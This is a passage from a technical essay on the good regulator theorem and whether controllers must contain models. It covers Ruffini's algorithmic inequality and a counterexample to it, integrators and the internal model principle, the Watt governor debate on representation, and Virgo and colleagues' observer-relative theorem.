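The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x and then stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The first billion digits of π do too. Ruffini's primer *A Gentle Introduction to the Algorithmic Agent and Kolmogorov Theory* points out that these digits pass any test for randomness although a short program generates them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) programs shorter than n − 1 bits, so more than half of all n-bit strings have a complexity of at least n − 1.

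Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so results about K hold only up to such a constant. Ruffini also requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. The values 2^(−length) then sum to at most 1 over all programs, so they can serve as probabilities.

The algorithmic mutual information of two programs W and R is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

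J(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R).

If both programs contain the same random table of 1,000 bits, each takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and so does the pair. They therefore share about 1,000 bits. Apart from small corrections, J can't exceed the complexity of either program. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves this limit for a closely related measure.

### World and regulator as programs

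In Ruffini's setting the world W and the regulator R are deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. The regulator receives the world's output and sends signals back. Ruffini compares two runs of the same world. In the "on" run it is connected to R, and in the "off" run to a null regulator that sends only zeros. Writing "on" and "off" for the two strings that the world puts out, the measure of success is

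Δ = K(off) − K(on).

R is a good algorithmic regulator if Δ is positive. R contains a model of W, in Ruffini's sense, if J(W:R) exceeds the small corrections. This requires only that knowing R shorten the description of W, so no part of R has to behave like W.

For a long record from a stationary random source, complexity per symbol approaches Shannon's entropy per symbol, so the new measure agrees with the old one where both apply. Neither measure accounts for whether an outcome is good. For example, a pacemaker that keeps an irregular heart beating has a negative Δ, because the flat line of a stopped heart is more compressible than a heartbeat.

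### Deriving the inequality

Ruffini gives each program a prior probability of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves it. By a result called the coding theorem, the programs that print a string x have a total prior probability of 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Now suppose that someone sees only the output of the on run and asks which world and regulator produced it. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of one particular pair is its prior probability divided by that total:

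P(W,R | on) ≤ C × 2^(K(on) − K(W,R)),

where C is a constant. The definition of J allows us to replace K(W,R) with K(W) + K(R) − J(W:R). The off run then puts a lower limit on K(W). Anyone who has W can print the off string by running W with the null regulator, so K(W) is at least K(off), up to a constant. Putting these together gives

P(W,R | on) ≤ C × 2^(J(W:R) − Δ − K(R)) ≤ C × 2^(J(W:R) − Δ).

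The last expression is Ruffini's main result. Ruffini interprets it as a penalty that halves a pair's posterior support for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ.

Ruffini drops K(R) in the last step to keep attention on J and Δ. That is valid, but the shorter formula makes a pair that shares Δ bits seem to escape the penalty altogether. A regulator must be at least as complex as the information it shares, so J − K(R) is at most a small correction above zero. The longer form therefore limits every pair to about 2^(−Δ), however much the two programs share.

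Ruffini infers from the inequality that J(W:R) is at most Δ − k with probability no more than C′ × 2^(−k), for some constant C′. Low shared information would then be exponentially unlikely, and J would lie close to Δ. But the inequality only limits the weight of each pair separately, so if there are enough pairs with little shared information, their combined weight can still be large.

### A player with a mute button

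Suppose a music player holds a recording of N random bits. It plays the recording unless the first signal it receives is a 1, in which case it plays N zeros. The regulator is a very short program that sends a 1. The output has a complexity of about N bits with the regulator off and only a few bits with it on, so the difference, Δ, is nearly N. Yet the regulator shares almost no information with the player, because so short a program contains very little. LuValle and colleagues make the general point that effective regulation can rely on simple, highly compressible mechanisms.

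There are about 2^N such players, one for each recording, and the same regulator silences them all. Suppose the string of zeros has a complexity of 10 bits, the regulator 15 bits, and each pair N + 30 bits. Ignoring constant factors, each pair has a posterior probability of 2^(10 − (N + 30)) = 2^(−(N + 20)).

| Length of recording, N | Weight of one pair | Number of pairs | Combined weight | Ruffini's limit for J ≤ 15 |
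|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2^(−120) | 2^100 | 2^(−20) | C′ × 2^(−75) |
| 1,000 | 2^(−1,020) | 2^1,000 | 2^(−20) | C′ × 2^(−975) |
| 10,000 | 2^(−10,020) | 2^10,000 | 2^(−20) | C′ × 2^(−9,975) |

Every pair satisfies the inequality, but the pairs' combined weight doesn't shrink as Δ grows. For 1,000-bit recordings, C′ would have to be at least 2^955, and longer recordings would need a larger value, so no constant works. If a recording is shorter than the run, the player's program also has to include the recording's length b, which takes at most about 2 log₂ b bits. The combined weight then falls no faster than about 1/b², which is still far slower than 2^(−b).

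In other pairs, the player and the regulator share nearly all their information. A different player flips a bit of its recording whenever the regulator sends a 1, and the regulator holds a copy of the recording and sends it. Every bit cancels, so the output is again all zeros. J is now about N bits. A joint description has to include the recording only once, so it again takes N bits plus a fixed overhead. If that overhead is also 30 bits, the copying regulators have the same combined weight as the muting ones. Otherwise the ratio of the two weights depends on the two overheads, but not on Δ. A larger drop in complexity therefore gives no reason to prefer a regulator that holds a copy of the recording to one that mutes the player.

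### Adding the unregulated run

The combined weight is 2^(−20), less than one in a million, because the most likely explanation of a string of zeros is a world that prints zeros with or without a regulator, and such worlds have a Δ near zero. Using what is known about the off run to exclude them might also rule out the mute button.

Ruffini's theorem refers to the off run, but according to a clarification, the posterior is conditioned only on the on run. The off run's complexity is used only to bound K(W) from below. If we also conditioned on that complexity, keeping only worlds whose unregulated output has complexity b, we would remove the worlds that always print zeros. The remaining pairs, including the muting pairs whose off run has complexity b, would all gain weight by the same factor.

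Seeing the off string is more informative, since it leaves only one possible recording. But the recording then no longer counts against the pair, because every remaining pair must account for it. All pairs that fit both strings have a total prior probability of at most about 2^(−N). The muting pair has a prior probability of 2^(−(N + 30)), so its posterior probability is at least about 2^(−30), however long the recording is. Even the inequality for a single pair fails when we condition on both strings, since its limit would shrink towards zero as N grew.

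### The later version

The journal version, Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (*Entropy*, February 2026), repeats both the inequality and the claim about low shared information. An appendix, also carried over from the 2025 version, would support the claim if its argument worked. The argument is that the posterior probability that a program k bits longer than necessary produced a given output falls as 2^(−k). But the proof shows that each extra bit at most doubles the limit on the number of programs that print the output, while halving each program's weight. These effects cancel, so the resulting bound is constant and does not decline exponentially.

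Both versions state that a single comparison between on and off runs can't establish that J is positive. They describe a world, much like the muted player, that prints zeros if the regulator's first Δ signals are all 0 and an incompressible string otherwise. As written, this example has no gap, because the null regulator also sends zeros, so the world prints zeros in the off run too. The example works if the first Δ signals must all be 1 instead.

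Ruffini calls such cases "rare but possible" and bounds their probability in balanced worlds, where each sequence of signals from the regulator leads to a different output. There are at most 2^(k+1) strings with a complexity of k or less, so if the signals are random, a drop of Δ bits below N has a probability of at most 2^(1−Δ). The player that flips bits is balanced, but the one with the mute button isn't. Random signals silence it half the time, because half of all sequences begin with a 1.

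Ruffini still draws strong conclusions from the result despite these caveats. The primer concludes that "the agent must contain a model", and the abstract of *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency*, a July 2026 preprint, invokes the theorem to say that a regulator carries a model of what it regulates.

### When the conclusion does hold

For some worlds, a large Δ does imply that much shared information, and the argument needs no prior over programs. Suppose that a short fixed procedure can recover the off string from R and the on string. With the bit-flipping player, one can feed the on string to R, see which signals it sends, and undo the flips. Given R, describing the off string then takes no more than about K(on) bits. Without R it takes K(off), so R saves at least Δ bits. Since W determines the off string, R must share at least that much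 with W:

J(W:R) ≥ Δ, up to logarithmic corrections.

Ruffini proves a related result for worlds in which W and the on string together determine R. In these worlds, J is at least K(R) − K(on), so a complex regulator that produces a simple output must share a lot of information with its world.

Muting breaks the condition for recovering the off string, because it turns every recording into the same zeros. It is like the reset action in the previous section, which removes a bit's entropy without using any information about its value.

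### What the approach gains and loses

Algorithmic mutual information is defined for the individual programs that represent one thermostat and one house, whereas Shannon's mutual information requires a probability distribution over thermostats and houses. Ruffini's framework can therefore treat a single run without assuming that the world is random, stationary or linear, and the derivation is the same whether or not the regulator uses feedback. But the theorem still relies on a probability distribution, a prior over programs instead of one over states, and nothing guarantees that engineers or evolution produce regulators in proportion to 2^(−length).

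Ruffini's thermostat example also shows that a regulator may count as having a model even if it shares little information with the system it regulates. A simple on/off thermostat qualifies because its rule reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature. The information it shares with the house can't exceed the length of that rule, however many bits of complexity it removes from the temperature record.

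The main practical problem is that no program can calculate K for every string. Ruffini suggests estimating Δ by compressing both records with the same software, such as gzip. The length of a compressed file plus the fixed length of the decompression program is an upper limit on complexity, but the difference between two upper limits can be higher or lower than the true Δ. If the player held the digits of π, a standard compressor could barely shrink the off run, so the estimated Δ would be large although the true value would be small. Some estimates also need a baseline. LuValle and colleagues note that one method, which adds up estimated complexities for small blocks of a record, generally gives a positive value even for a record of all zeros, so they recommend comparing the result with that of a blank record of the same shape.

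Estimating J is harder still, because it requires short descriptions of the world and the regulator, separately and together. Ruffini proposes inferring J from Δ instead, and recommends repeated paired runs with silent and random regulators as controls. A gap that persists across many tasks would be cumulative evidence of shared information. The mute button would also pass this test, since the same short regulator produces a large gap with every random recording.

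## Feedback control, the Watt governor and representation

Ruffini's inequality holds whether or not the regulator uses feedback, a distinction Conant and Ashby considered very important. They described feedback as "error-controlled" regulation because the regulator senses how far the outcome has already deviated and acts on that error. A "cause-controlled" regulator senses the disturbance itself and acts before the outcome changes.

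They illustrated the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet if ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive recorder in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. The nervous system senses the cold at the skin and responds before the blood cools, so the error-controlled reflex is normally only a reserve.

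Conant and Ashby called feedback "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" because it can't reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero. Cause-controlled regulation could in principle be perfect, but it is imperfect in the cow, whose blood temperature rises when it should stay the same.

### Feedback without memory

In *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, Conant (1969) describes error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A constraint here is any regularity, such as the weather at noon resembling the weather at eleven. Conant also finds that cause-controlled regulators are free of some of the limitations of error-controlled ones.

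The simplest regularity is a disturbance that never changes. Suppose the weather would shift a room S degrees from its target, and the regulator shifts it by R degrees, so the remaining deviation is Z = S + R. A proportional controller makes its correction a fixed multiple of the deviation. With a gain of 9, R = −9Z, and once the room has settled,

Z = S − 9Z, so Z = S/10.

The deviation is a tenth of what it would have been. If S is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, Z is −1, 0 or 1, and the root-mean-square deviation falls from 8.2 degrees to 0.82. But the entropy of the outcome is still 1.585 bits, because each disturbance leads to a different temperature.

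No other rule that uses only the current deviation can do better. Z determines R, and S = Z − R, so Z also determines S. For discrete disturbances, H(Z) therefore can't be lower than H(S), which means such a controller can't remove any entropy. This is a stronger limit than the one Conant and Ashby stated. If the temperature were the same in all weathers, the controller would receive the same reading every time and couldn't vary its response.

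The result is more about entropy than about feedback. Someone who cares only whether the room is within two degrees of its target would put all three outcomes in one category, which has zero entropy. The controller succeeds by responding to differences too small to matter to the occupants. If S varies continuously and we measure temperature to a fixed, very fine precision, the entropy falls by about log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

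The same reasoning limits how far the 1970 theorem applies to feedback. Conant and Ashby wrote that it applies equally well to both kinds of regulation, but in their feedback arrangement the regulator receives its information through S, not through Z. To hold the dial from the first section at 0, a regulator that senses only where the dial stops would have to play 0, 2 or 1 depending on the disturbance, while always getting the reading 0. No fixed rule can do that, so this regulator cannot use the best policy in the theorem.

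The gain-9 controller isn't optimal by the theorem's measure, but it still counts as a model in the mapping sense. Its settled correction, R = −0.9S, is a one-to-one function of the disturbance, so it carries all 1.585 bits of information about it.

### Adding an integrator

A controller with memory can do better. An integrator adds up past deviations and bases its correction on the total:

R(t+1) = R(t) − kZ(t).

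With a constant disturbance, the deviation follows Z(t+1) = (1 − k)Z(t). The table shows an example with S = 10 and k = 0.5.

| Step | Deviation Z | Correction R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −8.75 |
| 10 | 0.01 | −9.99 |

The deviation approaches zero for every S, and the correction approaches −S. The settled temperature therefore has zero entropy, even though the controller never measures the weather. Once the temperature has settled, all the information about the disturbance is in the controller's stored total and none is in its thermometer reading.

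Conant and Ashby's claim is thus false for the settled outcome but true for the period before it. After t steps the deviation is S/2ᵗ, and S can still be determined from it, however small it is. Feedback has to let some error occur, but with k = 1 the deviation disappears after a single step, so the only error is the initial one.

Wonham (2018) makes this comparison in engineering terms in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. Feedback alone needs a high gain to reduce the final error, whereas an integrator removes the error with a moderate gain, even if the system differs somewhat from what the designer assumed.

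That tolerance is a large advantage over cause control. Suppose the heating and cooling are 20% stronger than the designer thought, so that Z = S + 1.2R. The integrator multiplies the deviation by 0.4 at each step and still brings it to zero. A cause-controlled regulator that measures S perfectly and plays R = −S leaves a deviation of −0.2S, so with S = 10 the room stays two degrees off target for as long as the disturbance lasts.

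Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (2001) gives a similar example, using "feedforward" for cause control. A thermostat with only an outdoor sensor starts heating when the weather turns cold, even if someone indoors has just switched on the oven. The page argues that such mistakes eventually accumulate and destroy the system, and that only feedback can prevent this. That is too general, since the error in the room above stays at two degrees. The argument does apply to a robot that estimates its position by counting wheel turns, an example from the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A robot that steers one degree off course is about 1.75 metres off after 100 metres and 17.5 metres after a kilometre.

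Cause control has the advantage when disturbances don't last. If S takes a new, independent value at every step, the integrator always corrects for a disturbance that has already passed. With k = 0.5, the variance of the deviation is a third larger than with no regulation. This illustrates Conant's point about constraints, that an error is useful to the regulator only if it carries information about the next disturbance. Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same point with the example of a person who sees someone aiming a gun at them and should move before feeling the bullet.

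### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle extends the integrator result to changing signals. Under this principle, a feedback controller can keep the error at exactly zero only if it contains a copy of the rule by which the outside signal changes. Wonham proves a version for systems that settle from any starting point, assuming that outside events affect the controller only when there is an error and that the controller's behaviour over time reveals the state of the signal's source. He also shows that feedback is necessary if perfect regulation has to survive a rich enough range of changes to the system.

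For a constant disturbance, the rule is "stay the same", which is what an integrator's total does when the error is zero. Now suppose the disturbance alternates between 10 and −10. The integrator with k = 0.5 responds a step late, and the deviation ends up swinging between 13.3 and −13.3, which is worse than with no controller. A controller that reverses its previous correction before adjusting it,

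R(t+1) = −R(t) + 0.5Z(t),

halves the size of the deviation at every step. Once the error is gone, its correction alternates just as the disturbance does.

This is a more demanding sense of "model" than Conant and Ashby's, whose S had no rule for which state comes next. But the model concerns only the source of the disturbance, and the controller needn't contain anything that resembles the room. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects this sense with the one common in neuroscience. It shows that whenever an autonomous system has an internal model in the control theorists' sense, one can also interpret it as performing a particular kind of Bayesian filtering, that is, updating probabilities about a hidden state as observations arrive.

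### What a thermostat senses

Harwood explained the good regulator theorem using a thermostat that measures S, the outside temperature. Richard Kennaway, a persistent critic of the theorem, replied in the comments that "the ordinary room thermostat does not measure S. It measures Z," the room temperature. He concluded that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or any other control system that senses the variable it controls.

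Harwood answered that one can unroll the loop into a series of time steps. Another commenter corrected the resulting diagram so that the temperature at one step influences the action at the next, with no arrow from the disturbance to the regulator. Kennaway rejected unrolling, arguing that a thermostat has no time steps and that the unrolled diagram has an unlimited number of nodes, which one can handle only by relying on the repetition that makes it a loop.

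Unrolling the loop is sounder than Kennaway allows, because the integrator calculation above is an unrolled loop and one line of algebra covers all its steps. But Kennaway is right about the theorem, because the regulator in the corrected diagram has only past temperatures, whereas the 1970 proof gives S to the regulator. Harwood's version for partial information lets the regulator act on past readings, but it covers only a single action, not a loop in which each action changes the next reading.

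A defender of the theorem pointed out that it concerns optimal regulators, and that an ordinary thermostat is only good enough. Kennaway replied that precise temperature control doesn't require a more elaborate model either. One commercial device uses a single temperature sensor and a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Its manual gives no sign of a model. This shows that a simple controller can be very precise, but not that it is optimal. The defender noted that PID control isn't optimal in general.

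Someone else suggested a thermostat that senses only the weather and uses a good model of the house. Kennaway objected that the model would have to include the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, and the heat from people and pets. The designer would also need an indoor thermometer to calibrate it, and could have used that thermometer to control the heating instead.

In an earlier post, *Without models*, Kennaway defined a model as signals inside a system that relate to one another as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. He argued that the designer of a thermostat has such a model but doesn't put it into the thermostat. Some controllers do contain a model, such as the Smith predictor, which simulates a process with a long delay so that the controller doesn't have to wait to see the effect of each action.

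A commenter, Silas Barta, preferred to say a controller has a model whenever it shares mutual information with its environment. By that standard a thermostat has a model, since its sensor reading gives information about the room. Kennaway granted that the bent metal strip in a thermostat could count as a trivial, one-variable model of the temperature. But a thermometer contains the same strip and controls nothing. The thermostat succeeds because of its rule, "turn on if below T1, turn off if above T2", and Kennaway held that this rule isn't a model of anything.

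Mutual information also depends on which part of the system is measured. Suppose a room at 20°C loses 1 kilowatt when it is 0°C outside and half a kilowatt when it is 10°C. A thermostat with a 2-kilowatt heater then runs it half the time at 0°C and a quarter of the time at 10°C. A neighbour could work out the outdoor temperature from the electricity meter. But the thermostat doesn't store the fraction of time the heater runs, since its state is only "on" or "off".

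Kennaway and Wonham agree about how a PID controller works but disagree about whether it contains a model. Kennaway wrote that there is no model in a PID system, only in the engineer who designed it. Wonham treats the controller's integrator as a familiar example of an internal model. The integrator's total is also a single variable, so Kennaway could call it a trivial model too. But unlike the thermostat's bent strip, the total helps explain why the controller succeeds, because the final error is zero only if the total comes to match the disturbance. Kennaway's case is therefore stronger for the room thermostat than for the PID controller.

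### How the Watt governor works

Philosophers had a similar argument about an older machine. A steam engine tends to speed up when its load falls and slow down when its load rises. James Watt's centrifugal governor counteracts this without any electronics. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), describes the mechanism:

1. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle, and swing outwards and upwards as it turns faster.
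3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so that rising arms partly close it.
4. The engine receives less steam and slows down.

If the engine is too slow, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

Let θ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, ω the spindle's speed in radians per second, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity, and r a measure of friction. The angle then obeys

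θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′,

where θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes and θ″ is its acceleration. The rotation drives the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back, and friction damps their swing. At a constant speed the arms come to rest where the first two terms cancel:

cos θ = g/(lω²).

With 30-centimetre arms, the angle is about 34° at 60 revolutions per minute and 47° at 66. Below about 55 revolutions per minute, the arms hang straight down.

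The governor is roughly a proportional controller. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to open further, which requires lower arms and therefore a slower engine. If the arms settle at 47° under a light load and 34° under a heavy one, the engine settles at 66 revolutions per minute under the light load and 60 under the heavy one. Each load has a different settled speed, so for a discrete set of loads the governor removes no entropy from the outcome, like the controller with a gain of 9.

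### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to argue that cognition might not be computation, and that a mind might work more like a governor than like a computer. He contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates the change required, adjusts the valve and starts again. The computational governor would contain representations, and separate parts would carry out its steps in order. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor does the same job without representing anything.

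Van Gelder rejects the common first thought that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, partly because standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. For him, something is a representation if it stands in for something else and another part of the system uses it as a stand-in. Watt needed the engine's speed to control the valve, but speed can't move a valve directly, so the arms convert it into a position that can. Van Gelder's own explanation describes this chain from speed to arms to valve.

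Van Gelder also argued that the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed, since the arms lag whenever the speed changes. Bechtel answers that a representation can be wrong. A detector built to warn of radiation leaks would still represent leaks even if it had only ever given false alarms. The lag supports Bechtel's case, because when angle and speed disagree, the valve follows the angle. Pushing the arms up by hand would slow an engine running at the right speed, just as holding a candle under a thermostat makes the room colder (an exercise in *Without models*).

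Van Gelder considered his deepest argument to be that the arms and the engine continuously influence each other, so neither simply follows the other. He argued that representation is too simple a concept for this relationship. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it. The integrator supports Bechtel's reply, since its total comes to match the disturbance even though the total and the room's temperature continually affect each other.

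Bechtel's definition is undemanding, however. The rod that connects the arms to the valve carries information about the speed, and the valve uses that information, so by the same reasoning the rod's position also represents the speed. Bechtel accepts that these are very low-level representations, and suggests that van Gelder's target may be higher-level ones, such as concepts or symbols. An agent may need those to plan around things that aren't present, which the governor can't do. If the spindle came loose from the flywheel, the arms would drop and open the valve, however fast the engine was running.

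Van Gelder and Robert Port allowed that the states and parameters of a dynamical system can have "a representational status", which leaves less to disagree about than the governor debate suggests. A psychology blog presented van Gelder's argument sympathetically in *What else could it be?* (2010). In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), the blogger still liked the argument but thought Bechtel's reply might be partly right.

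The philosopher Anthony Chemero asked what calling the arm angle a representation adds once we have the governor's equations. For the governor, it adds very little, because the equation and the linkage already show that the speed moves the arms and the arms move the valve. It could add more in a system with hundreds of variables, where it isn't obvious which variables track something outside the system and which others depend on those. Zednik (2011) argues that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and so may be open to "representation hunting", the search for parts that represent something.

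### Agents with no obvious model

Artificial life research provides more complicated cases. In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. In one, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp. It reliably reaches the lamp without storing the lamp's position or a map of the room.

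Randall Beer used simulated evolution to design small neural networks for agents that catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agents sweep back and forth beneath an object before staying under it or moving away. Their success depends on their movement as well as on the network's activity, so studying the network alone can miss much of how they tell the shapes apart.

Virgo and colleagues take artificial-life systems with "apparently no model in sight" as a sign that the 1970 theorem doesn't extend easily beyond its restricted setting. Braitenberg's vehicle is a clear example, since it regulates its direction by sensing its own error, the difference in light between its two sensors. Beer's agents are weaker evidence. Their networks have internal states that persist over time, and the absence of an obvious model doesn't show that nothing in those states tracks the object. (The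 next section discusses the models that Virgo and colleagues attribute to such agents from outside.)

### Which kinds of model the governor has

Whether the governor is a model depends on the definition, and the definitions discussed so far give different answers.

| Definition of a model | Does the governor qualify? |
|---|---|
| Its action is a function of the system's state (Conant and Ashby) | Yes once the engine has settled, but not while its speed is changing |
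| It has mutual information with its environment (Barta) | Yes, about both the speed and the load |
| One part stands in for something outside and another part uses it (Bechtel) | Yes, the arm angle stands in for the speed |
| It contains a copy of the rule by which the disturbance changes (Wonham) | No, even for a constant load |
| It makes predictions that some agent can use (Thobani) | No |

The Watt governor doesn't contain a model of a constant load by Wonham's definition, even though the rule for such a load is only "stay the same". To model a constant load, a controller needs something like an integrator, which can hold any correction while the error is zero. The governor's arms have just one resting angle at the correct speed, so the governor can't hold the valve further open for a heavy load without letting the engine slow down.

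Suppose the governor's arms, instead of setting the valve directly, drove a screw that kept turning the valve for as long as they were away from their proper angle. If the engine settled, it would then settle at the same speed under every load. The arms would also return to the same angle, so they would no longer carry information about the load, and the position of the valve would be the governor's record of it.

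## Models attributed by an observer

All the definitions applied to the Watt governor treat having a model as a fact about the governor. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo and colleagues treat it as partly the observer's choice. They prove that if an agent keeps a system within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change as they should when new readings arrive. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this one covers every good regulator, but some of the models are trivial.

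### Staying inside a good set

The agent has an internal state a, and its environment has a state e. Each step has three stages:

1. The agent takes the action d(a) that its state dictates.
2. That action and e together determine the environment's next state, e′, and a sensor reading, o.
3. The reading and a together determine the agent's next state, a′.

Nothing is random, so each pair (a, e) has exactly one successor, (a′, e′). The agent receives only the reading, which may reveal little about e′.

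The observer chooses a good set G of acceptable pairs. Because G contains pairs, the goal can concern the environment, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25°C, or the agent itself, as when an animal keeps its own body warm.

The agent is a good regulator if there is a nonempty set F of pairs, called a regulating set, such that every pair in F is also in G and has its successor in F. A system that starts in F therefore never leaves it and always meets its goal.

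In a simple example, a room has four possible temperatures, 1 to 4, of which 2 and 3 are good. At each step the temperature rises by one if the heater is on and falls by one if it is off, but stays between 1 and 4. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the heater on at 2 or below and off at 3 or above. The table follows the four good pairs (temperature 2 or 3, heater on or off) for one step.

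| Heater and temperature now | Next temperature | Heater next | Still good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 2 | 3 | Off | Yes |
| Off, 3 | 2 | On | Yes |
| On, 3 | 4 | Off | No |
| Off, 2 | 1 | On | No |

The first two pairs lead to each other and the last two lead out of the good range, so the only regulating set is F = {(on, 2), (off, 3)}.

### Beliefs that change consistently

A belief map b assigns to each agent state a set b(a) of environment states, which the observer interprets as the ones the agent considers possible. The agent is certain of the environment's state if the set has one member, and knows nothing about it if the set contains every environment state.

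To decide how such beliefs should change, Virgo and colleagues imagine a person who knows that the environment is somewhere in a set B, takes action d and then gets reading o. This person can work out where the environment may be now:

update(B, d, o) = {e′ : for some e in B, action d leads from e to e′ and produces o}.

The person may also forget some of this, and adopt any larger set that contains the update. A belief map is consistent if the agent's states follow the same rule, so that for every state a and reading o,

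update(b(a), d(a), o) ⊆ b(a′),

where a′ is the state that the agent enters on reading o. If b(a) makes a reading impossible, the update is empty and the rule allows any belief to follow it.

A regulating set provides a belief map directly. One reads each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that F pairs with it:

b(a) = {e : (a, e) is in F}.

For the thermostat, "on" then means believing that the temperature is 2, and "off" means believing that it is 3. A person who believed it was 2 and had the heater on would expect it to be 3 next. The next reading is 3, and it switches the thermostat to "off", the state that stands for 3.

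Forgetting does not occur in this example, but it would if every temperature were good. The set {(on, 1), (on, 2), (off, 3), (off, 4)} would then also be a regulating set, with "on" meaning "1 or 2" and "off" meaning "3 or 4". When the heater is on, the next temperature is 2 or 3, and a reading of 3 rules out 2. But the thermostat then switches off, and "off" means only "3 or 4", so it has forgotten part of what the reading revealed.

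### Why regulation and consistent belief coincide

The goal G also defines a map g, where g(a) is the set of environment states that G pairs with a. An agent is a *subjective* good regulator if its belief map b is consistent, b(a) is non-empty for at least one a, and b(a) ⊆ g(a) for every a. The last condition means that the agent, as interpreted, always believes its goal is met.

The theorem states that an agent regulates with good set G and regulating set F exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with the maps g and b made from those sets. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

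- F is non-empty exactly when some b(a) is, because a pair (a, e) in F is the same thing as a member e of b(a).
- F lies inside G exactly when b(a) lies inside g(a) for every a, for the same reason.
- F contains all its successors exactly when b is consistent. To see this, take any agent state a and sort the members of b(a) by the reading they produce. All those that produce o send the agent to the same state a′, and their successors make up update(b(a), d(a), o). These successors stay in F exactly when the whole update lies in b(a′), which is the consistency rule.

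The theorem needs forgetting because F may also pair a′ with environment states that the system reaches by other routes, in which case b(a′) contains more than the update.

Since the good set may concern only the agent, Virgo and colleagues add the informal corollary that every good regulator of itself has a model of its environment. For example, if an animal keeps its body at a steady temperature, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about the weather.

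### Interpretation maps and the intentional stance

The belief map is a simplified version of the probabilistic interpretation map in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). The interpretation map assigns each state of a machine a probability distribution over a hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the new state stands for the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. When the hidden variable may change over time, this updating is Bayesian filtering.

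One of their examples is a counter that stores the difference between the numbers of two kinds of observation. Suppose it goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. An observer can interpret the counter as working out which of two equally likely coins someone is tossing. If one coin lands heads two thirds of the time and the other one third, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so a count of 3 means odds of 8 to 1. If the coins land heads three quarters and one quarter of the time, the same count means odds of 27 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the counter favours either. Consistency depends only on how the machine responds to its inputs, so the beliefs an observer attributes to it can be consistent but false, as they would be if there were no coin.

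Bayes' rule excludes some interpretations. Suppose a finite machine can jump at random from any state to any other on any input. Bayes' rule allows only one posterior for a given belief and input, so all the states the machine might jump to must stand for the same belief, and the machine has only trivial interpretations.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals and actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that acts for reward without seeing the full state of its environment. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as an agent, under a given interpretation, if the beliefs attributed to it change consistently and it always takes the best action according to those beliefs.

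This line of work is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (*True Believers*, 1981). The alternatives are to use the laws of physics or to assume that the thing will work as designed. Dennett counts anything as a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo replace predictive success with consistency between the interpretation and the machine's physical dynamics.

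The two tests give different results for a lectern. Dennett imagines interpreting the lectern in a lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett disqualifies it because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Consistency alone can't exclude the lectern, since a belief that never changes is easily consistent.

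### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which succeeds merely by existing. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the environment is in F. This belief never changes, and it remains acceptable because an environment that was in F a moment ago is still in F now. F may be a very complicated set, but the complexity belongs to the environment and the observer's description of it. The untouched radio that counted as a model of the weather in the mapping sense is a regulator of the same kind.

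A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects is at the other extreme. If there are four suspects and each clue rules out half of those remaining, the detective's belief narrows from four people to two and then to one, and the clues determine who remains. Here the attributed model reflects what the detective has found out.

The paper also uses the doorstop to reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers. Every good regulator has a model in the new sense, but designers don't have to build the model first, and doing so for a doorstop would waste time.

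### What the beliefs add to the regulating set

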